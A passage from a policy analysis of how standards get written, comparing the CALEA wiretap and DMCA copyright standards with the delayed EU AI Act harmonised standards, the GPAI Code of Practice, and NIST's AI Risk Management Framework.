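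FERC's refusal was probably reasonable, given the state of the standards and the limits of FERC's authority. Many smart grid devices are on local networks, which state regulators oversee, so if FERC had adopted the standards, it still would not have been clear that every utility had to use them. The 2007 Act also gave FERC no organisation it could order to revise and resubmit them. When the industry objected to a smart grid standard, FERC could only wait for agreement, whereas under the 2005 Act it could approve an imperfect NERC standard and order a better one.

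## Wiretap and copyright standards left to industry

Congress also relied on industry to agree on technical standards in two laws of the 1990s, one on wiretaps and one on online copyright. Both laws offered a safe harbour in return. Phone companies had a standard about three years after the wiretap law passed, but copyright owners and online services had not agreed on one 24 years after the copyright law.

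### The duty to support wiretaps

In the early 1990s, police found newer phone networks hard to tap. The FBI gave Congress 183 examples of technology hindering lawful surveillance, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2000). The main causes were cellular networks that could not handle many wiretaps at once and features such as call forwarding.

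Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which became law on 25 October 1994. It gave phone companies four years to make sure that police with a court order could get the content of a suspect's calls and "call-identifying information", such as the numbers the suspect dials. Police need a warrant based on probable cause to hear the content, but an officer can get the numbers just by certifying that they are likely to be relevant to an investigation. Much of the later argument was about information that didn't clearly belong to either category.

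The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act bars law enforcement agencies from dictating how companies design their equipment. Under *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, a company complies if it follows a published standard that an industry association or standards body has adopted to meet the Act's requirements. The attorney general must consult the industry but cannot veto the standard.

The duty applied whether or not a standard existed, so companies could not avoid it by failing to write one. A court could order a company to comply if the company could have complied by acting in time. Fines could reach $10,000 a day.

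The Act also made the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the fallback regulator. Any agency or person could petition the FCC to write a standard if industry had produced none, or if they considered industry's standard deficient. The FCC's standard had to use cost-effective methods, protect communications that police had no authority to intercept, and keep costs low for residential customers. It also had to encourage new technology and allow a reasonable time for the transition.

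Congress also eased the duty by letting the FCC grant extensions of up to two years each when a company couldn't comply in time with available technology. Companies didn't have to modify equipment installed by the start of 1995 unless the government paid for the changes or the company replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment.

### Objections from both sides

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body, published its wiretap standard, J-STD-025, in 1997 after two years of proceedings and extensive negotiations with the FBI. The FBI and the Justice Department thought the standard did too little and petitioned the FCC to add nine capabilities, known as the punch list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, thought the standard did too much and asked the FCC to remove two provisions.

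In 1999 the FCC kept both provisions and required six of the nine punch-list items, two of them only in part. Trade associations and privacy groups then challenged parts of the order in court.

| Capability | Source | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the antenna a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call | J-STD-025 | Kept | Upheld |
| Data that travels in packets | J-STD-025 | Kept | Upheld |
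| Digits dialled after a call connects | Punch list | Added | Struck down |
| Who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | Punch list | Added | Struck down |
| Signals from features such as call forwarding | Punch list | Added | Struck down |
| Network signals such as busy tones | Punch list | Added | Struck down |

On 15 August 2000, the court found that the FCC had not explained why the four punch-list items counted as call-identifying information, which the Act defines by a call's "origin, direction, destination, or termination". The FCC had treated a call-waiting tone as an origin and a busy signal as a termination without giving reasons.

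The FCC handled cost no better. It relied on five software suppliers' forecasts of their own revenue, which totaled $916 million for J-STD-025 and $414 million for the punch list. The FCC called the 45% that the punch list added "not so exorbitant" but could not say how large an increase would be exorbitant.

The digits dialled after a call connects raised the hardest privacy problem. Some are phone numbers, for instance when a caller uses a calling card. Others are bank account or prescription numbers typed into an automated service, which are closer to the content of a call. The FCC's order would have required companies to be able to give police all of these digits, even when police had authority to collect only phone numbers. Commenters had suggested ways to protect the other digits, but the FCC rejected them mainly because they would burden police. The FCC's lawyer told the court that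 the agency had approached privacy with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

Packet data raised a similar problem. Each packet has a header with its address and a body with part of the message. Phone companies argued that they couldn't separate the two, while the FBI said that police equipment could. The FCC kept the provision but asked TIA to study better ways to protect privacy. The court accepted this and added that police would still need proper legal authority to obtain the content.

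The judges stressed that Congress had given industry "the first crack at developing standards". The FCC had to show what was deficient in the industry's standard before changing it. Antenna location and packet data had an advantage in court because TIA had included them in its standard, so the industry had already accepted their cost. The ruling therefore prevented the FCC from simply adopting the FBI's list, but it also gave the industry's original standard considerable legal protection.

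The industry and the privacy groups shared only some interests. TIA and two phone companies concentrated on the dialled digits, which were the most expensive item. But TIA itself had written the antenna provision, which the Center for Democracy and Technology said would turn mobile phones into tracking devices.

### Later deadlines and internet calls

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Original deadline in the Act | October 1998 |
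| J-STD-025, apart from packet data | June 2000 |
| Packet data | September 2001 |
| The four capabilities the court had struck down | 2002 |
| Broadband and internet calls | May 2007 |

After the ruling, the FCC gave fuller reasons and required the four capabilities again, with a deadline in 2002. Even the June 2000 deadline came five years and eight months after the Act. Writing the standard took about half of that time, and disputes over the text and waiting for manufacturers to build the equipment took the rest. The average rule in GAO's 2009 study took less time, although GAO measured only the time to a final rule.

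Internet calls were harder to cover because the Act excluded internet access. The FCC still decided that broadband companies and internet calling services had obligations similar to those of phone companies. An appeals court upheld that decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

This time the FCC was stricter about the deadline, 14 May 2007. It limited extensions to equipment and services deployed before 25 October 1998, which excluded most of the newer technology (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*). Industry bodies were already developing standards with law enforcement agencies, and the FCC thought it premature to intervene unless someone filed a petition. A provider could follow one of those standards or hire a "trusted third party" to help it comply (Federal Register (2006)).

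The FCC could therefore extend the law to a new technology without waiting for Congress to amend it. But internet calls did not become subject to the duty until more than 12 years after the Act.

### What counts as a standard technical measure

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. To qualify for this safe harbour, a service must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It must also accommodate "standard technical measures" and not interfere with them. A measure qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

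- Copyright owners use it to identify or protect their works.
- It came from a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers, in an open, fair, voluntary process that involved several industries.
- Anyone can obtain it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- It does not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems.

Fingerprinting is one candidate for a copyright standard. A record label supplies a recording, and software turns it into a compact fingerprint. The software then compares each new upload with its database of fingerprints. When it finds a match, the label can block the upload or allow it and earn money from it.

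In 1998, congressional committees urged companies to start talks quickly. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report*, published in May 2020 after a five-year study, found that nobody had designated any technology in more than twenty years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2022) returned to the subject in a letter to two senators and received 57 comments. A few rights holders and technology companies argued that existing tools already qualified, but most commenters disagreed.

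### Why nobody has agreed on a measure

Groups representing authors, film studios and record companies mostly blame the platforms' incentives for the lack of a measure. Until one exists, the condition in the DMCA requires nothing of a platform. Once one exists, a platform that interferes with it could lose its safe harbour. The law requires service providers to agree to a measure, so they can block it by staying out of the talks. A platform that has built a good tool may also prefer to keep control of it. YouTube's fingerprinting system, Content ID, is open mainly to larger copyright owners.

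Platforms and their trade associations answer that online services are too varied for common measures. Google told the Copyright Office that a single requirement would be unworkable for many services, especially small ones. An electronics industry representative said Content ID cost tens of millions of dollars, and a small discussion site would have little use for it. Amazon and others added that voluntary tools already work better than anything a broad committee would produce.

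Each side's explanation serves its own interests, so statements against those interests are more informative. A representative of the film studios told the Office in 2016 that the process may have failed because platforms varied so much and the technology changed so quickly. On the other side, several large platforms have voluntarily built tools that do more than the DMCA requires. These tools show that the platforms don't object to the technology itself, but they also fit the complaint that platforms want to control who uses it.

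Congress had offered the copy protection on DVDs as a model for voluntary agreement. The Copyright Office suggested in 2022 that this example may help explain the failure. The film industry owned major patents on DVD players, so manufacturers had to negotiate with it. Copyright owners had no comparable leverage over websites.

The law's wording also made agreement harder. It does not define "broad consensus", specify how many industries must take part, or name a body to decide whether a measure qualifies.

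Web crawlers, programs that search websites automatically, are much simpler than Content ID, and many platforms use them to index the internet. In 2020 the Copyright Office saw no obstacle to recognising them as a standard technical measure except the lack of a forum to vote on it. Platforms' incentives may also help explain why crawlers had not been recognised, which the great variety of platforms doesn't explain well. Copyright owners told the Office that some platforms block crawlers that look for infringing copies. If crawlers became a standard technical measure, those platforms would have to stop blocking them or risk losing their safe harbour.

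### The search for a regulator

In 2020 the Copyright Office suggested that Congress could give it authority to oversee the development of measures. Two senators went further in March 2022 by introducing the SMART Copyright Act, which would have had the Office choose measures every three years and require platforms to use them, according to the Copyright Alliance's *DMCA Legislative Reform*. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, 32 signatories from civil society, business and universities argued that the bill would make services and users less certain which measures they had to use. The bill did not pass.

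By December 2022 the Office no longer wanted the job. It told the senators that it lacked the resources and the breadth of technical expertise, and that any likely budget increase would not be enough. Critics also objected to government mandates in general, fearing that required tools would quickly become outdated and would remove lawful material, since software can't reliably recognise fair use, such as a short quotation in a review. Even the film studios, which supported the bill, worried that a mandated tool might become the lowest common denominator.

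The Office instead recommended three smaller changes to the DMCA:

1. Define "broad consensus" as substantial agreement among the industries that a measure directly affects.
2. Let a tool that one company developed qualify if copyright owners and service providers later designate it.
3. List the factors for deciding whether a measure's costs are substantial.

These changes would remove some obstacles. For example, a tool for identifying songs would no longer seem to need photographers' support. But platforms as a group could still withhold their agreement, so the changes probably wouldn't produce a measure that most platforms opposed.

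The Office also read the DMCA as requiring platforms only to let copyright owners use a measure, not to run it themselves. A standard is therefore less of a threat to platforms than some of them suggest, although a platform that accidentally disabled a measure while changing its software might still lose its DMCA protection.

The biggest change since then came on 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' music piracy. Under the ruling, a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

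Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but warned that the majority's rule would "eviscerate" the safe harbour (Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*). A provider has less reason to meet the DMCA's conditions if it is unlikely to be liable without them. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not determine who is liable (Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep meeting the conditions for extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*). Still, the ruling weakens the main penalty for interfering with a standard technical measure, so copyright owners would gain less from such a measure.

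Members of Congress have also proposed an approach that needs no agreed standard. Related bills in both chambers would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*.

### How far incentives explain the difference

| | CALEA | DMCA |
|---|---|---|
| If no standard exists | Companies still have the duty | Services have nothing to accommodate |
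| If a standard exists | Following it proves compliance | Interfering with it can cost a service its safe harbour |
| Who must agree | An industry body | Copyright owners and service providers |
| Fallback | The FCC, on petition | None |

A standard gave phone companies a sure way to meet a duty they already had, whereas for platforms it would only add a condition to protection they already enjoyed. This is probably the main reason for the difference, but the duty under CALEA was weaker in practice than the statute suggested. The FCC extended the first deadline by 20 months, and for a large phone company the daily fine might have been cheaper than new equipment.

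It also mattered that TIA could publish J-STD-025 while the FBI and privacy groups still objected to it, and that they could then take their complaints to the FCC. If CALEA had required all of them to agree first, there might have been no standard in 1997, since they were still fighting over its contents three years later. Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches avoids this problem because it relies on documents that already existed.

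The technical tasks also differed. Phone companies provided similar services and had to meet the needs of one kind of user, the police. The DMCA covers thousands of services, from internet providers to search engines, and every kind of work from songs to photographs. CALEA's extension to broadband weakens this explanation a little, because industry bodies began writing standards for a more varied group of companies once those companies had a duty and a deadline. But intercepting one customer's traffic is still a narrower task than recognising every copyrighted work.

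A fallback regulator, which the EU's AI Act also provides for, would not have solved the copyright problem quickly. The FCC already regulated the phone companies, and it still needed about four years, including the court case, to settle the objections to J-STD-025. The Copyright Office had less technical expertise and a much wider range of services to consider. With fallback authority, it could probably have recognised a simple measure such as web crawling, but it might still have been unable to set a fingerprinting standard for every kind of work.

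## European standards for the AI Act

Like the American wiretap law, the EU's AI Act imposes duties whether or not a standard exists, so companies have the same reason to want one. The duties are broad and fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Among other things, providers must manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system.

The standards were late anyway. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect, by 12 to 16 months.

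### From request to Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. For AI, those details are the job of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee called JTC 21 to write AI standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

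1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the text in JTC 21's working groups. Commission officials attend, but they don't vote or write any of it.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies take a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard.
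5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, an authority that doubts a system built to it has to show that the system breaks the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

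EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The earlier dates below come mostly from *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation on JTC 21's work. The later ones come from the reference site Longterm Wiki, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
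| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, due August 2026 |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 enters public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

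EN 18286 took three years and two months from request to adoption, the same as the first American voting guidelines under the 2002 Act and less than the average rule in GAO's 2009 study. The Commission reviewed it in three months, whereas FERC took about a year to review each of its later grid standards. Commission officials had followed the drafting for years, which probably shortened the review.

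According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets out how a provider in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system. A company that follows it is presumed to comply only with the Act's duty to have such a system. Other standards cover the accuracy and security of the company's AI.

### Nine areas without a cited standard

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. EN 18286 covers quality management, including the monitoring of systems after sale, and it appears to be the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited by late 2026. That leaves nine areas:

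- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- automatic record keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check a system against the Act

JTC 21 doesn't plan one document for each. It has been working on a general "trustworthiness framework", on standards for risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and on others for datasets, bias and computer vision.

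EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from public enquiry to citation. As a rough guide, a draft that entered its enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the same pace would be cited in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before the first high-risk duties apply. Drafts that are further along, or that skip the formal vote, could be ready sooner. But companies also need time to read a standard and change their products.

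### Why the drafts were late

The first deadline was never realistic. The Commission allowed 23 months, but it made its request before the EU had finished the Act, so the drafters had the final legal text for only the last nine months. In the 1970s, the National Bureau of Standards expected a standard written with an industry committee to take about five years, on subjects that were far better understood than AI.

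JTC 21 also couldn't adopt an existing text, unlike OSHA with its forklift rule. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had been available since 2023. The Commission examined it and ruled it out because its concept of risk and its aim differed too much from the Act's. Broadly, the international standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

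The presentation to the Council gives more reasons for the delay: the subject was complex and new, agreement took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment on the draft in addition to the national bodies. In a separate article on the delay, Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established good practice to write down.

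In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission and research staff reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission judges drafts by a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible.

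The European standards have to be specific enough for an auditor to use, a much stricter requirement than NIST set for its Cybersecurity Framework, which took a year. A committee can quickly agree that people should be able to oversee an AI system, but it is far harder to write a test that two laboratories could run on the same system and get the same answer. This requirement probably explains some of the European delay.

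In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments on each one. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. EN 18286 did go to a vote, so they apparently didn't apply the second change to it.

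Under the second change, when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, JTC 21 leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. A consumer group could point out an error during the enquiry, and the Commission could still cite the uncorrected text. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, but they gave no date for finishing it.

The first change mainly affects committee members outside the small group, who lose much of their influence over the wording while it is still easy to change. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, but this does not mean those organisations agreed.

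### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
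| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Without the postponement, providers would have faced the August 2026 duties with no cited standard, since even EN 18286 missed that date by ten weeks. They would have had to work out for themselves what the broad requirements meant and then persuade an authority that they were right.

A compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, attributes the change to two delays. The standards were late, and the member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. JTC 21 had no control over the second delay.

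The Omnibus also had a wider political aim, and there would have been a case for it even if the standards had been finished. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to reduce administrative burdens on business, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), a bulletin coordinated by ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The final law also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

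The change in dates during negotiations is some evidence of how much each reason mattered. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will not begin early even if JTC 21 finishes early. Fixed dates have the advantage of letting companies plan, but a legislature worried only about missing standards could have kept the link. Late standards seem to explain why the EU had to act by August 2026, and the other reasons help explain how it acted.

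The postponement creates a problem for future deadlines, because companies that don't want the Act's duties have learned that a late standard can help delay them. Some of these companies send experts to JTC 21. American computer manufacturers had a similar interest in delay in the 1970s. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the other causes are enough to explain the delay.

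### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the committee's members by interest. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that, of 143 members, the group found 55% represented companies or consultancies, 23 (16%) were academics and 13 (9%) represented civil society.

The Commission, by contrast, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the surveys classified experts differently. A self-employed consultant, for example, might count as corporate in the first and independent in the second. The membership may also have changed in between, and people who answer a questionnaire about diversity may not be typical of the committee.

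Outsiders can't settle the matter. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform that requires a personal login. The platform lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer, and the Commission says it has no official figures. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who said what in a meeting or whom the speaker works for.

A head count is a crude measure of influence anyway. An expert whose employer pays for the time can attend every meeting, while a volunteer may manage a few. The EU tries to make up for this with grants to four organisations. These are its average annual amounts for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part:

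| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU grants |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The money has bought some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286 and is responsible for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as a contributor to EN 18286 from the start. ECOS mostly monitors the work. The Commission says the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

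The Commission argues that companies should have a central role in the committee because they have the technical knowledge and will be the standards' main users. This is true, but it was also true of the power companies that wrote themselves exceptions from the first grid standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's count shows that companies are in a position to shape the text. Only the successive drafts could show whether companies weakened the text, and CEN and CENELEC keep those drafts confidential.

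### Two court rulings and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The secrecy matters more because of two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as an Irish dispute over crushed stone, which a builder blamed for cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The contract referred to a harmonised standard. The court ruled that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It added that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

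The second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, was about free access to standards that form part of the law. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards. The Commission refused because of copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

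National bodies earn money by selling standards, so the ruling threatens part of their income. It does not cover the stages before a standard is cited. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, but argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The public can therefore be sure of free access to a standard only when it is too late to change it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on the draft then.

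In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to require consultants to name their clients. Her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed to an earlier statement in which the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho thought this was hard to reconcile with the rulings.

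The Commission replied more carefully. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. But it rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with its engineers.

This is a convincing argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it gives little reason not to disclose them, since the committee could keep its industry engineers and publish their employers' names. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, but a list of employers would not obviously reduce sales of standards.

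In a further letter in April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It credited the Commission with meaningfully reviewing the standards' substance and trying to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.

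The Ombudsman's decision clears only the Commission, because she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Her suggestions are not binding. The question that *Public.Resource.Org* left open will probably stay open until someone requests JTC 21's minutes and challenges a refusal in court.

### Fundamental rights in a technical committee

Most harmonised standards deal with physical safety. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards that also reduce risks to fundamental rights. According to Anjinho, this requires "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

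A standard on bias involves such a choice. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate screening tool would pass only those 60 and 30, so it would pass the first group at twice the rate of the second. To pass 45 from each, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first group and pass 15 unqualified people from the second.

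The first tool passes and the second fails if the standard tests for equal error rates, but the results are reversed if it tests for equal pass rates. Engineers can measure either, but they can't determine from engineering alone which kind of equality the law should protect.

The European consumer organisation BEUC objects to leaving such questions to standards bodies. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it says in particular that these bodies should not define ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC also wants the EU to write product laws with enough substance that standards committees have little left to interpret, and to check each proposal for hidden delegation of lawmaking.

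The Commission answers that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that member states and the Parliament can object afterwards. Those checks work best when a standard plainly contradicts the Act. They help less when the Act doesn't address an issue, as in the hiring example, because a reviewer has nothing to compare the committee's choice with.

BEUC's approach also has a drawback, because if JTC 21 left out every choice about rights, each provider would make those choices itself, with even less scrutiny than a committee gets. It would be better for the legislature or the Commission to decide such questions openly and let the committee write the tests. But that also takes time, and the EU had already passed the Act when JTC 21 reached the details.

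### The radio equipment standards

European standards have also come late in fields other than AI. Smith points to medical devices, machinery and cement, where the revision of one standard has taken more than a decade. The closest comparison is EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as phones, smart toys and baby monitors.

The EU postponed its cybersecurity requirements for these products from August 2024 to August 2025 because the standards weren't ready. The Commission cited EN 18031 in January 2025, which gave manufacturers six months to prepare. Until then, as Smith explains, nearly all of them had to plan on paying a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. After the citation, they could use the standard to assess their products themselves.

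The Commission attached restrictions when it cited EN 18031. For example, the standard gives no presumption of conformity to a product that lets its user go without a password. The Commission can therefore accept most of a flawed standard without endorsing the weak parts, much as FERC approved grid standards while ordering changes. It may need to do the same for AI standards that skip the formal vote.

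Missing standards add less to the cost of assessment under the AI Act than they did for radio equipment. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, a provider assesses its own system with or without a standard. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, where a provider that hasn't fully applied a harmonised standard must go to a notified body. Most other providers lose legal certainty when standards are missing. That loss is a reason for postponement, but a weaker one than manufacturers of radio equipment had.

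### A code written outside the standards bodies

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. For these the EU used a Code of Practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting, and about a thousand participants sent comments. Work began in September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but before the duties for these models began in August.

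The code took less time partly because the independent experts could settle disputed wording themselves, whereas JTC 21 needs consensus among experts from more than 20 countries. The code was also written for fewer companies, since only a few build the most advanced models.

The other reason is that it left more open. One of its commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for serious risks, and requires the company to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret that commitment. It found that the part about the four responsibilities most needed clarification, and supplied a detailed checklist. If JTC 21 had submitted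 wording like the code's, the Commission's reviewers might well have sent it back as too vague.

The code also has less legal effect than a standard. It is voluntary, and signing it gives a company no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard or a specification from the Commission can give. But because general-purpose AI changes so fast, a loose text on time, with clarifications afterwards, was probably more useful than a precise one years later. Companies had something to follow from the first day, and the Commission could see which parts caused trouble before trying to tighten them.

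### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

The Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline, depart from what it asked for or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good.

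FERC has no such power over the grid standards. The August 2026 deadline has passed, so the Commission could argue that it meets the first condition for the overdue standards. Whether it meets the second is less clear while JTC 21 keeps producing drafts.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish the standards and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

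Limited capacity is probably one reason for this reluctance. The Commission found about a dozen people to review the drafts in 2025, but writing tests for nine areas would be a much bigger job than reviewing drafts. Like JTC 21, the Commission would also face some requirements for which nobody has yet established good practice. The US Copyright Office turned down a similar role in 2022 because it lacked the staff and expertise.

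The Commission's power to adopt common specifications could still be useful for one or two narrow subjects. Record keeping, for instance, is easier to specify than human oversight, and the Commission could write a specification for it while JTC 21 worked on the rest. The specification need not be permanent, because the Commission must repeal it once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

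## NIST and AI standards in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Its main law on AI standards, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, assigned work to NIST but imposed no duties on companies. The Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The Act made the framework voluntary and gave NIST two years to write it. It also required NIST to update the framework periodically but did not specify how often.

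NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. The framework took about half as long as the average rule in GAO's 2009 study. But NIST didn't have to decide how safe an AI system must be, which would probably have taken much longer.

### What the framework asks for

The framework has 72 items under four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for AI risks.
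- Map: describe what a system is for and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and whether to go ahead with the system at all.

Under Measure 2.6 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation should test regularly for safety risks and show that the remaining risk does not exceed its "risk tolerance". NIST does not set this tolerance. Suppose two companies build tools that suggest drug doses, and each tool gives 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 tests. If one company tolerates 5 in 1,000 and the other only 1, the first can release its tool and the second has to keep improving its tool, though both have followed the framework.

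NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using an AI system if its risks are unacceptable, for instance because they are catastrophic. The organisation itself decides whether the risks are unacceptable.

NIST had a good reason to leave numbers out of the framework, because no single tolerance would suit everything it covers, from spam filters to surgical robots. That reason is weaker for the profile, or supplement, that NIST published in July 2024, which covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code). The profile covers 12 risks, including false information and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions, but it sets no pass marks either.

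NIST wrote the profile under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The profile survived the revocation because a NIST document doesn't lapse with the order that requested it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. Those changes would affect which harms the framework mentions but wouldn't make it easier to tell whether a company had followed it.

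### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced AI. It had an initial budget of $10 million, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by December 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki.

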